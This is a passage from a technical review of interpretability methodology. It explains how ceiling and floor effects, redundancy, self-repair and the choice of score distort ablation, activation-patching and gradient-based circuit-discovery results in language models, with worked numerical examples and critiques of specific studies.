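Li and Subramani don't match the control by layer, which would mean drawing its components from the same layers as the target. An early component feeds every later one, so removing it may harm performance on almost any task, while a random set drawn from the whole network will contain many late components. Most of Huang's heads are in the earliest layers, so a layer-matched control would have been a stricter comparison than one drawn from the whole network.

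A control may also need to match the size of the change. The 2024 study of massive activations zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size and found no loss of performance. This rules out the number of activations zeroed as the explanation, but not the size of the disturbance, because zeroing a massive activation changes the network's state far more than zeroing a median one.

Near a ceiling, removing a control can have little effect on accuracy for the same reason as removing the target, which is that almost all the margins stay positive. Suppose the margins on a test are normally distributed with a mean of 8 logits and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the target contributes 3 logits to every margin and the control contributes 2, removing either leaves accuracy above 99.9%. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the target does nothing or that ablation in general does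 no damage. If the target contributed 6 logits instead, removing it would lower accuracy to 91%. The target would then seem decisive and the control irrelevant, although the target contributes only three times as much.

Another task's circuit can serve as a control for specificity. With the same circuit-finding method, Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy on average by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The random control had suggested that the heads and MLP layers matter for most of the tasks, and this control suggests that they matter about equally for other tasks. But a floor effect could also explain the small difference. If both ablations left almost no right answers, the drops in accuracy would be nearly equal even if ablating the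 task's own circuit reduced the margins much more.

### Effect per unit of perturbation

A researcher can also divide an ablation's effect by the size of the perturbation, instead of matching perturbation sizes. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, shows that this can reverse a conclusion. Noël studies sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. To ablate a feature, Noël subtracts its direction, multiplied by its current strength, from the residual stream. The effect is the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the ablation, and the perturbation size is the length of the subtracted vector.

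Noël compared rarely active features from a trained dictionary for the model Gemma-2-2B with equally rare features from an untrained, random one.

| Measure | Trained relative to random | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 | 0.039 |
| KL divergence per unit of perturbation | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 | 0.011 |

Both rows cover the same features, but the trained features matter less than random ones by the first measure and more by the second. The two ratios imply that ablating a trained feature changed the residual stream only about 40% as much as ablating a random one.

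Noël recommends reporting the effect per unit of intervention size, because the interventions being compared differ in size. This is reasonable for measuring how sensitive the model is to a direction. But a feature may be important because it is large, and measuring how much the model's predictions depend on the feature as it normally occurs requires the raw effect.

Dividing the effect by the size of the perturbation also assumes that the effect grows in proportion to that size, but KL divergence doesn't when the perturbation is small. The divergence is zero at the intact output and can't be negative, so at first it grows with the square of the size. Halving a small perturbation cuts the divergence to a quarter and the divergence per unit of size to a half, so dividing by size still favours large perturbations. In Noël's comparison, dividing by the square of the size would put the trained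 features even further ahead. Size-matched controls like Kousar and Zia's avoid the problem because they need no division.

The comparison used only 40 trained and 35 random features from one model. Noël also reports withdrawing five other claims during the project and warns that several effects that looked significant on a small set of texts disappeared on a larger one.

Noël also found that features whose directions feed strongly into the output logits tended to have larger effects, but the strength of this correlation depended on the score. It was 0.33 for KL divergence per unit, 0.30 for raw KL divergence, 0.23 for the absolute change in the top token's probability, and 0.10 for whether the top token changed. We would expect this order if the bounded scores saturate. But the top token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases, and Noël notes that this rarity would weaken the last correlation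 even without saturation.

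## Telling a ceiling effect from redundancy and self-repair

Even with a well-chosen replacement value and control, ablating a component may leave the score almost unchanged. Four of the explanations mentioned at the start then remain:

- The component does nothing for the task.
- The score is saturated and hardly registers the component's contribution.
- Another component already does the same work in the intact network (redundancy).
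- Later components make up for part of the loss (self-repair).

### Redundancy as an OR gate

The simplest model of redundancy is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. In an invented example, heads A and B both signal that "John" occurs twice, and either signal is enough to make a later head favour "Mary". The table compares this network with one in which A and B each independently add 2 logits to the margin.

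| Heads removed | Margin with OR gate | Margin with adding heads | Answer in both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | right |
| A | 3 | 1 | right |
| B | 3 | 1 | right |
| A and B | −1 | −1 | wrong |

Accuracy can't distinguish the two networks, because their answers are the same in every row. In the second network, each head contributes its full 2 logits and neither substitutes for the other. The accuracy pattern looks like an OR gate only because an answer counts as right whenever the margin is positive.

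A real OR gate is also a kind of ceiling, but it is inside the network, like the name mover head's saturated attention in an earlier example, so recording margins doesn't avoid it.

### Why joint ablation in accuracy doesn't prove redundancy

A common test for redundancy is to ablate two components together and compare the loss with the sum of their separate losses. A larger joint loss is taken as a sign that the components compensate for each other. This test can be badly misleading near a ceiling.

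Suppose the margins on a test are normally distributed with a mean of 4 logits and a standard deviation of 1. Two components each add 2 logits to every margin and don't interact.

| Components removed | Mean margin | Accuracy | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 99.997% | |
| either one | 2 | 97.7% | 2.3 points |
| both | 0 | 50% | 50 points |

Removing both components lowers accuracy 22 times as much as removing one, and 11 times as much as the sum of the separate losses. But each removal lowers the margin by the same 2 logits, so there is no redundancy. The margin model described earlier explains the excess: the first removal takes away most of the margin, and the second pushes it below zero on half of the items. The interaction is removable, since it disappears when the loss is measured in logits.

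Log-probability has the same problem to a lesser degree. If two components each contribute 2 to a logit difference of 4 on a two-choice item, removing either one lowers the log-probability by 0.11 nats. Removing both lowers it by 0.68 nats, about three times the sum of the individual effects.

The sign of the error can also change. If the mean margin on the test is 1 instead of 4, removing either component alone lowers accuracy by 68 points and removing both lowers it by 84, which is 62% of the sum. The same two components would seem to compensate for each other when the mean margin is 4 and to overlap when it is 1.

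Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested for redundancy this way in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then removed units from its 20-unit first hidden layer, singly and in pairs. The intact network classified 94.6% of 10,000 test images correctly. Removing some pairs lowered accuracy by more than the two separate removals combined, which they took as evidence that the paired units represent the same features. For one pair, more than half of the images of the digit 6 were classified correctly when either unit was removed alone but incorrectly when both were removed.

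An OR gate would do this, but so would simple addition. If two units each contribute 2 logits, every image with a margin between 2 and 4 is still classified correctly after either unit is removed, but not after both are. The network has a second hidden layer that could contain real OR gates, so Meyes and colleagues may be right about some pairs, but we can't tell which ones from accuracy.

Some researchers use "redundancy" for the opposite result. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ablated groups of features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and measured how much features in a later layer changed. The joint effect was 0.74 of the sum of the individual effects for pairs and 0.59 for triplets, and it exceeded the sum in only 0.14% of the triplet measurements. Kendiukhov concludes that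 the features carry redundant copies of the same information, and that the model has no logical gates that need several of these features at once.

The second conclusion doesn't follow. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so removing either of two inputs lowers the output as much as removing both. The ratio is then 0.5, and with three inputs it is a third. AND gates therefore produce ratios below one, while backups of the OR kind produce ratios above one. Ratios below one could also come from overlapping effects on a later feature, or from a floor, if the later feature can't fall any further after the first removal.

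### The "Hidden Heroes" result

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found a larger gap between single and joint ablation. Ye trained small transformers with 16 attention heads and 4 MLP layers to sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Ye ranked the components by gradient size, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a component's weights, and by the accuracy lost when each was ablated. "Gradient bloats" are components that rank much higher by gradient than by ablation.

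Over ten training runs, ablating a single bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while ablating the bloats together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times greater than expected from the individual ablations, and concludes that the bloats form a redundant circuit and compensate for one another.

The ratio of 14 comes from dividing the joint loss by the *average* single loss, but if the effects were additive, the joint loss would equal the *sum* of the single losses. For two bloats, that sum would be 6.2 points and the ratio about 7. The paper doesn't state clearly how many bloats Ye removed together, but it reports 35 bloat heads across the ten runs. If Ye removed all the bloat heads in each run, the ratio would be about 4. Selection also partly explains the small single losses, because a component counts as a bloat only if it ranks low by ablation, and some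 components will have met that condition by chance.

The runs also differ a lot. In one, single ablations lowered accuracy by 9 points on average and the joint ablation lowered it by only 14, less than the sum of two average single drops. In two others, the joint ablation removed all of the intact model's accuracy (73 and 72 points), so the score was at its floor and the damage may have been larger than measured.

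Intact accuracy was between 64% and 78%, which seems too low for a ceiling to explain the rest. Ye chose the list lengths to keep accuracy between 20% and 75%, on the grounds that effects are too small to measure reliably above that, although two runs in the results are at 78%. The simple version of the ceiling argument assumes that all the margins follow one normal distribution. In that case, ablating two components that each lower accuracy by 3.1 points from the intact average of 70.7% would together lower it by only about 6 points. A loss of 43.8 points would take about thirteen such components, in a network with 20, so this version of the argument fails here.

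But margins needn't follow one normal distribution. Suppose the network can sort 70% of the lists, with margins that have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and is far from correct on the other 30%. Removing one of the two components from the earlier example then lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, and removing both lowers it by 35. The second drop is again 22 times the first, even though intact accuracy is only 70% and the components don't interact. An average score well below 100% therefore doesn't rule out a ceiling among the items that the network can solve.

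Ye's scoring rule makes this more plausible, because a list counts as correct only if every number is in the right place. If errors on a list of eight were independent, a whole-list accuracy of 70.7% would mean that the network places about 96% of individual numbers correctly, and the 26.9% accuracy after the joint ablation would mean that it places about 85% correctly.

Ye reports no margins, so the question remains open. Redundancy is a reasonable guess, because most of the bloats are in the first two layers and work largely through later ones, where an internal ceiling could arise. Measuring the margin of each number under the same ablations would help settle it. If ablating the bloats together lowered the margin by about the sum of the drops from ablating them singly, there would be no need to suppose that they compensate for one another.

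### Measuring self-repair with direct and total effects

Self-repair needs a different measurement, because it concerns how the rest of the network responds. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use two quantities from causal inference. With z as the logit of the answer, and with signs chosen so that a helpful component has positive effects, they are:

- total effect T = z(intact) − z(component ablated, later components recompute their outputs)
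- direct effect D = z(intact) − z(component ablated, all other components keep their intact outputs)

The total effect is the ordinary ablation effect, measured in logits. The direct effect covers only what the component itself writes towards the answer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = D − T

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3.

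McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how the direct effect of each later layer changed. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this compensation by later layers the Hydra effect.

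A second mechanism involved the late MLP layers. In the intact network, these often lower the logit of the most likely answer. When an earlier layer no longer promoted that answer, they lowered its logit less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Since the measurements are in logits, a ceiling on accuracy or probability can't explain this recovery.

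The second mechanism can register as self-repair even though no other component takes over the removed head's work. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the right answer and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The head's importance is 1 if importance means what the head itself adds to the logit, and 0.3 if it means how much the logit falls without the head.

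Researchers can distinguish a backup from anti-erasure by examining each later component separately. After the ablation, a backup contributes more than it did in the intact model, while an erasing component's contribution becomes less negative.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in individual heads on ordinary text, using several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They found it in many later heads, but it was incomplete and noisy. For the same head, the repair could be almost zero on one token and larger than the head's original direct effect on another, where ablation *improved* the prediction. An average such as 70% therefore can't be used to correct the result for a particular head or prompt.

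McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, because they work by supplying information to later layers. A small direct effect is therefore no evidence that an early component is unimportant, and comparing D with T reveals little about repair in early layers.

### Normalisation as a source of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for attention heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no later heads or MLP layers can compensate for an ablated head. They traced it to the final normalisation step. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

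The step divides the stream by a scaling factor. Let S be its value in the intact run, S′ its value after ablation and r = S/S′. If nothing else responds, their formula becomes

T = rD − (r − 1)z

The first term is the direct effect, slightly enlarged, and the second is the gain from enlarging the intact logit z. Because z is often much larger than D, a small change in scale can offset most of the loss. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on an answer whose logit is 10, and ablating it shrinks the stream so that r = 1.05, then T = 0.525 − 0.5 = 0.025, which is 95% smaller than the direct effect. A change of this size is realistic, since Rushing and Nanda report that zero-ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M shrank the stream by about 5%.

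The same formula holds for logit differences, with z as the intact difference. With the same D and r, the total effect is 0.425 when the intact difference is 2, but only 0.025 when it is 10. The head therefore seems to matter less where the network is more confident. This looks just like a ceiling effect, so it can mislead anyone who chose the logit difference because it has no upper limit.

The replacement value affects how often r exceeds 1. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found r above 1 for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with outputs from other text, 99% with an average and 100% with zeros. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or keeping the scaling factor fixed at its value in the intact model.

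Across models, they estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. This rough estimate covers only the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects, and they limited each value to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios varied wildly. They warn that the 30% average could partly reflect normalisation outweighing the whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

The reason networks repair themselves is unclear. Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads in GPT-2 come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but the model in the Hydra study repaired itself despite being trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that several layers can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it signals that the job is done. To support this, they fed the input of the name mover heads to the backup heads in GPT-2,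 and the backups started copying names. But they also say that some basic kinds of head don't seem to be repaired, so the idea can't be a complete explanation.

### Finding the backups

The indirect object task provides the clearest case of self-repair measured in logits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three main name mover heads from GPT-2 small changes the logit difference between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Because this excess is in logits, it is much better evidence of compensation than an excess in accuracy would be.

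Researchers already knew which heads were the backups in this case, but in others they have to find them, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a known set of components, such as the name movers, and ablates each remaining head twice, once with the set in place and once with it removed. The heads whose effect grows most when the set is removed are the likely backups. On the indirect object task, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation.

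Removing the name movers makes the network less certain, so a score with a ceiling would make the remaining heads look more important even if their contributions had not changed. In the two-choice example above, removing the second component raises the loss by 0.57 nats if the first is already gone, five times as much as if the first is intact, although the second contributes 2 logits in both cases. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids this problem by measuring changes in logits and weighting them by the intact network's probabilities, whether or not the name movers have been removed. A head that contributes the same amount in both conditions gets a score of zero.

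Two further checks support the result. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, which ranked above another head only 40% of the time. When the experimenters removed the name movers but held the identified backups at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell sharply, so those heads were doing the repair.

The method also completed circuits better than random selection did in eight other models from six architecture families. This is the most direct sign that self-repair extends beyond the older models in the two earlier studies, but the detailed evidence about known backups still comes from GPT-2 small.

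### When patching and ablation disagree

Redundancy is also a common explanation when patching a component changes the answer but ablating it doesn't. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that patching and ablation can disagree even without OR-gate redundancy or repair. The theory assumes that components' contributions to the margin add together. Patching a component then changes the margin by the difference between its contributions on two prompts, while ablating it changes the margin by its contribution on one prompt.

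In Khemais's example, with the signs reversed so that a positive margin means the correct answer, the margin on one prompt is 1, and several components each contribute 0.5 to it. On a second prompt, which calls for the other answer, each contributes −1 to the margin. Patching any one component from the second prompt into the first lowers the margin by 1.5, to −0.5, and the answer changes. Removing any one component lowers the margin by 0.5, to 0.5, and the answer stays the same. Judged by whether the answer changes, every component is sufficient and none is necessary.

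Scoring only the answer explains part of the disagreement, but some remains when effects are measured in logits, where patching has three times the effect of removal. The effect also depends on the replacement value. If the two prompts are equally common, mean ablation replaces 0.5 with 0.25 × (−1), or −0.25. The margin then falls by 0.75, which is half the effect of patching and still not enough to change the answer.

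Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial look-up tasks. In one of them, patching the first MLP layer changed the answer in 85% of cases, while removing the relevant directions from that layer's weights left 57% of answers correct. The contrast is less sharp than in the theory, since the removal still spoiled 43% of the answers.

The theory works less well when components respond to one another. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, its predictions got worse as the measured interaction grew (a rank correlation of −0.83). A cut-off that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed when Khemais applied it to all 39. The experiments used tiny networks and come from a single-author preprint, so the arithmetic is more useful than the experiments for judging results from large language models.

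### A diagnostic table

The four explanations can also apply at once. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 2 logits and later components repair 70% of it, which leaves a total effect of 0.6 logits. On a test with a mean margin of 4 logits and a standard deviation of 1, removing the component lowers accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. Self-repair offsets most of the direct effect, and the remainder barely changes accuracy because of the ceiling.

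The best starting point is therefore the margins or logit differences from the single ablation, with the normalisation factor held fixed. If these fall clearly, the accuracy score was saturated. If they fall little or not at all, a large direct effect suggests self-repair or anti-erasure. If the direct effect is also small, the component may be useless, or it may be redundant and work through later components. Only a joint ablation with the right partner can distinguish these two cases. Failing to find a partner is weak evidence that none exists, because the backup may be a group of components or may lie outside the set the researcher tried.

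The table gives the typical prediction of each explanation on its own.

| Cause of the null result | Single ablation, in logits | Joint ablation, in logits | Direct and total effect | Accuracy on harder inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The component does nothing | no change | same as ablating the other component alone | both about zero | still no loss |
| The score is saturated | clear fall | about the sum of the single effects | about equal if the component writes directly to the answer | the loss grows as intact margins shrink |
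| Another component already does the same work | little or no change | much more than the sum | both about zero if a later component reads the shared signal | little loss unless the other component fails on these inputs |
| Later components compensate | smaller fall than the direct effect | more than the sum if the ablation includes the backup | direct effect larger than total effect | the unrepaired part starts to show, though repair varies between inputs |

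## Consequences for finding and testing circuits

A ceiling or floor effect can hide components that belong in a circuit when researchers search for them, and it can make an incomplete circuit look complete when researchers test it.

### Noising and denoising start from different scores

In an invented example, a network chooses between two answers, with a logit difference of 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. Switching a helpful component's activation from its corrupted to its clean value raises the logit difference by 2 in either run. Doing the same with a harmful component lowers it by 2.

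| Patch | Logit difference | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful component, noising | 4 to 2 | falls by 10.1 points | falls by 0.11 nats |
| Harmful component, noising | 4 to 6 | rises by 1.6 points | rises by 0.02 nats |
| Helpful component, denoising | −4 to −2 | rises by 10.1 points | rises by 1.89 nats |
| Harmful component, denoising | −4 to −6 | falls by 1.6 points | falls by 1.98 nats |

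Patching either component barely changes the log-probability in noising but clearly changes it in denoising, because log-probability has a ceiling and no floor. Measured by probability, the harmful component looks less than a sixth as important as the helpful one in both directions, because patching it pushes the probability towards a limit it is already near. This is why Zhang and Nanda missed harmful heads. Accuracy doesn't change in any row.

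The corrupted prompt determines how close to the floor denoising starts. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) corrupted the indirect object task by replacing the repeated name with a third name. GPT-2 small's logit difference between the two original names fell from 3.80 to 0.03, making them about equally likely. Counting only those two names, a patch that adds 2 to the logit difference then raises the correct name's probability from about 50% to 88%, in the range where probability rises fastest with logit difference.

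Limits inside the network cause errors that changing the output score cannot fix. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the logit of "Prize" if it receives both words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's output stays at its floor until it receives both words, so restoring the head's output has no effect while "Peace" is missing. Similarly, the output of an OR gate stays at its ceiling until both inputs are removed.

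Noising and denoising also set different standards for a complete circuit. In the same example, denoising two connections (from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron) restores the answer. To keep the answer while noising everything else, a researcher has to leave three connections intact, including the one from the head to the neuron. Successful denoising may therefore identify only a cross-section of the circuit.

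### Estimating ablation effects from gradients

Circuits are often described in terms of edges, the connections between pairs of components. By Zhang and colleagues' count, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and GPT-2 XL has 2,235,025. Patching them one at a time takes a separate run of the network for each, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. For a score S and an activation a, the estimate is

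E ≈ (a(clean) − a(corrupted)) × dS/da

The gradient dS/da is the slope of the score with respect to the activation, measured in the clean run. One backward pass computes it for all edges.

The estimate would be exact if the score were a linear function of the activation, but it can fail completely on a curve that flattens. The standard illustration is f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises until x reaches 1 and is flat after that. If x is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the true effect of the change is f(2) − f(0) = 1.

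| Where the gradient is measured | Gradient | Estimate (gradient × 2) |
|---|---|---|
| At the clean value, x = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| At the corrupted value, x = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Averaged along the path from 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The curve is flat at the clean value, so the component seems to have no effect when the gradient is measured there. Measuring the gradient at the corrupted value gives twice the true effect, because the gradient is 1 on that half of the path and 0 on the other half. Averaging the gradient along the whole path gives the true effect.

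Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used this function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They require a feature to get a non-zero score if two inputs differ only in that feature and produce different predictions. Plain gradients violate this requirement. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path between the two inputs.

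In practice, the gradient is averaged over a limited number of points. With points at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the average gradient of min(x, 1) is 0.6 and the estimate is 1.2. With points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the estimate is 0.8.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the single-gradient estimate to every edge. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), ranks edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps the top ones as the circuit. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. On two of three tasks, EAP matched circuits that people had worked out by hand more closely than the slower method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which patches edges one by one.

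EAP doesn't work with KL divergence, the score that the slower method's developers recommended. The divergence has its minimum at the intact output, so the gradient there is zero, and EAP estimates zero importance for every edge, no matter how much the edge matters or how uncertain the network is about its answer. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific scores, such as the logit difference. Averaging the gradient along a path would also avoid it, because the gradient is no longer zero once the activations have moved away from their intact values.

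Even with the logit difference, the estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching effects in a small transformer that completes Python documentation, and the estimates explained only 27% of the variance. They infer from the best-fit line's slope of 0.53 that EAP overstates effects by a factor of about two. That inference is doubtful, because a correlation this weak produces a slope of about a half even if the estimates and the real effects are equally large on average. But they also traced individual outliers by moving an edge's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. In those cases, the logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope did exaggerate the effect.

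### Averaging along a path

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov combined EAP with integrated gradients to make EAP-IG, which interpolates between the corrupted and the clean prompt in several steps and averages the gradients. With one step, it is the same as EAP. With two steps, it found an unfaithful circuit for the greater-than task, meaning one that didn't reproduce the full network's score. With three or more steps, the circuits were about equally faithful on the three tasks tested, and they chose five steps to be safe.

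Five steps is fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for an accurate average. Hanna and colleagues argue that accuracy isn't very important here, because EAP-IG finds faithful circuits even though its scores don't closely match the real patching effects. So the scores are useful for choosing edges, but we shouldn't read them as ablation effects.

One reason for the mismatch may be that EAP-IG changes the whole prompt at once. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later component computes min(A + B, 1). Patching A alone has no effect, because B alone keeps the later component's output at 1. But if both heads' outputs fall together from 1 to 0, the gradient with respect to A is 1 on the second half of the path. A and B therefore each get a score of 0.5, which differs from the effect of patching either head alone.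 The two scores add up to the effect of patching both, and both heads could enter the circuit.

### Saturation of the score and saturation inside the network

A gradient can be close to zero because either the output score or something inside the network has levelled off, and these two causes need different fixes.

Suppose a network chooses between two answers with a logit difference of 5, and corrupting an edge would lower it by 8, to −3. The log-probability of the right answer would fall by 3.04 nats. But its initial slope with respect to the logit difference is only 0.0067, so the gradient estimate of the fall is 0.05 nats, about 57 times too small. With the logit difference as the score, the estimate is 8, which is exact if the network's internal computation is linear.

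In this two-answer case, the flat part of the score shrinks the estimates for all edges by the same factor, so the ranking of edges on a single prompt stays the same. The ranking can change when a researcher averages over prompts, because the prompts on which the network is least certain then dominate the average. Saturation inside the network is worse for rankings, since it shrinks the estimates for some edges but not others.

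Zhang and colleagues give an example of internal saturation. On the indirect object task, they tracked the gradient for one edge of GPT-2 small along the straight path that EAP-IG uses, and found it was close to zero over the first and last fifths. Their score on this task is the logit difference, which has no ceiling, so the near-zero gradients must come from inside the network.

| What is flat | Does switching to the logit difference help? | Does averaging along a path help? |
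|---|---|---|
| The output score | yes | it recovers the effect on that score, which may still be small |
| A step inside the network | no | yes, with enough points |
| The response to one component, because another does the same work | no | only if the path changes both components together |

Relevance patching, a newer method that Li and Subramani also used, handles internal saturation in a single backward pass. For certain steps, such as activation functions that map zero to zero, it replaces the gradient with the ratio of output to input. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, that ratio is 0.5 and the estimate is 1, which is correct. The method also treats each head's attention pattern as fixed, so it omits effects that come from changing where a head attends.

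### EAP-GP

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) described saturation along the path as a weakness of integrated gradients. Zhang and colleagues designed EAP-GP to avoid this saturation when finding circuits. EAP-GP starts from the clean activation and repeatedly steps in the direction that brings the network's output closest to its output on the corrupted prompt, instead of following a straight line. It then averages the gradients at the points along this path.

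The reasoning behind EAP-GP is only partly convincing. The path average on min(x, 1) is right only because it includes the flat half, so flat stretches are not errors in themselves. They become a problem when a method uses so few points that hardly any land where the curve rises. EAP-GP also multiplies the average gradient from its curved path by the straight-line change in activation, so its scores may differ from the true effect even with many points. On min(x, 1), it can't take its first step because the gradient at x = 2 is exactly zero and gives no direction. Real gradients are rarely exactly zero, though, and EAP-GP takes a full-sized step even when they are tiny.

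Its value therefore depends on its results. The table gives the faithfulness of the circuits that each method found in GPT-2 small for the indirect object task. A faithfulness of 100% means that the circuit reproduces the full network's average logit difference.

| Edges removed | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 0.1% | 42.5% | 41.1% |
| 98.7% | 35.4% | 45.1% | 44.8% |
| 98.4% | 53.1% | 49.7% | 59.9% |
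| 98.1% | 50.2% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| 97.8% | 47.6% | 66.2% | 73.5% |
| 97.5% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 80.1% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise a gain of 17.7 points over EAP-IG, which comes from the last row. In three of the other rows, the two methods perform almost equally. EAP-GP had larger gains on subject-verb agreement, where it led by nearly 23 points when 98.7% or 99.0% of edges were removed. On the indirect object task in the larger GPT-2 XL, its lead over EAP-IG never exceeded 3 points. EAP-GP is also slower. At the 97.5% level in GPT-2 small, it took 233 seconds, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP.

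Zhang and colleagues tried 3 to 20 steps and found that 4 or 5 were enough. Using more sometimes reduced faithfulness. They suggest this happens because the gradients shrink near the end of the path, which makes the fixed-length steps erratic and adds noise.

Adding edges to a circuit can also lower its faithfulness, as the table shows for EAP between 98.4% and 97.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to ranking by absolute value, which also selects edges that harm performance. But harmful edges are part of how the full network works. A circuit that includes them may describe the network better even though it scores lower, which is a weakness of the faithfulness score.

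### The faithfulness formula

Normalised faithfulness is

F = (S(circuit) − S(corrupted)) / (S(intact) − S(corrupted))

S(intact) and S(corrupted) are the full network's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. S(circuit) is the score on the clean prompt when every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from the corrupted prompt. F is 0 if the circuit scores the same as the full network on the corrupted prompt and 1 if it matches the intact network. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version for their indirect object circuit, dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the intact network's.

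When the denominator of the faithfulness score is small, trivial differences between circuits look large. When GPT-2 small was tested on naming the country for a given capital, its logit difference was 0.25 on clean prompts and −0.28 on corrupted ones, a gap of 0.53. Two circuits whose logit differences are 0.05 apart would differ in faithfulness by 9 percentage points on this task, but by only 1.3 points on the indirect object task, where the gap is 3.77.

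The problem is worse if the researcher computes the ratio separately for each prompt. Suppose the intact logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is almost 100%. The ratios for the separate prompts are 75% and 10,000%, and their average is over 5,000%. If the second intact value were −0.01 instead, its ratio would be −10,000%.

Leaving harmful heads out of a circuit can push its faithfulness above 100%. Suppose the helpful heads raise the logit difference by 8 and the harmful ones lower it by 4, so the intact model's difference is 4. By the simpler formula, a circuit of all the helpful heads and no harmful ones scores 200%. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and no harmful heads scores 100%, even though it omits heads of both kinds. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence penalises deviations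 in both directions, but it isn't specific to the task.

Finally, a bounded score can make different circuits look equally good. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, with a logit difference of 6 on clean prompts and −6 on corrupted ones. One circuit reaches a logit difference of 5 and another only 3. Their faithfulness is 92% and 75% when measured by the logit difference, but 99.6% and 95.5% when measured by the probability difference. A researcher who requires 95% on the probability difference would accept both circuits.

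Zhang and colleagues used the probability difference to score the greater-than task and found the methods nearly tied. With 97.5% of edges removed from GPT-2 small, one of their tables gives 97.6% for EAP-IG and 99.8% for EAP-GP, but another gives 99.5% and 99.0%, so it is unclear which method did better. They attribute the small differences to the simplicity of the task. The bounded score may also contribute, but it can't fully explain such ties, because EAP-IG and EAP-GP both reached 100% on a gender-bias task in GPT-2 XL that was scored with the logit difference, which is unbounded.

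### How the test changes the faithfulness of one circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The procedures differed, for example, in whether whole components or single edges were ablated, the replacement value and the token positions affected. They also differed in the direction of patching and whether the circuit or everything outside it was patched. The last two choices give four possible tests, and a ceiling or floor affects each one differently.

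| Prompt | Patch | Expected if the circuit is right | How a limit can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
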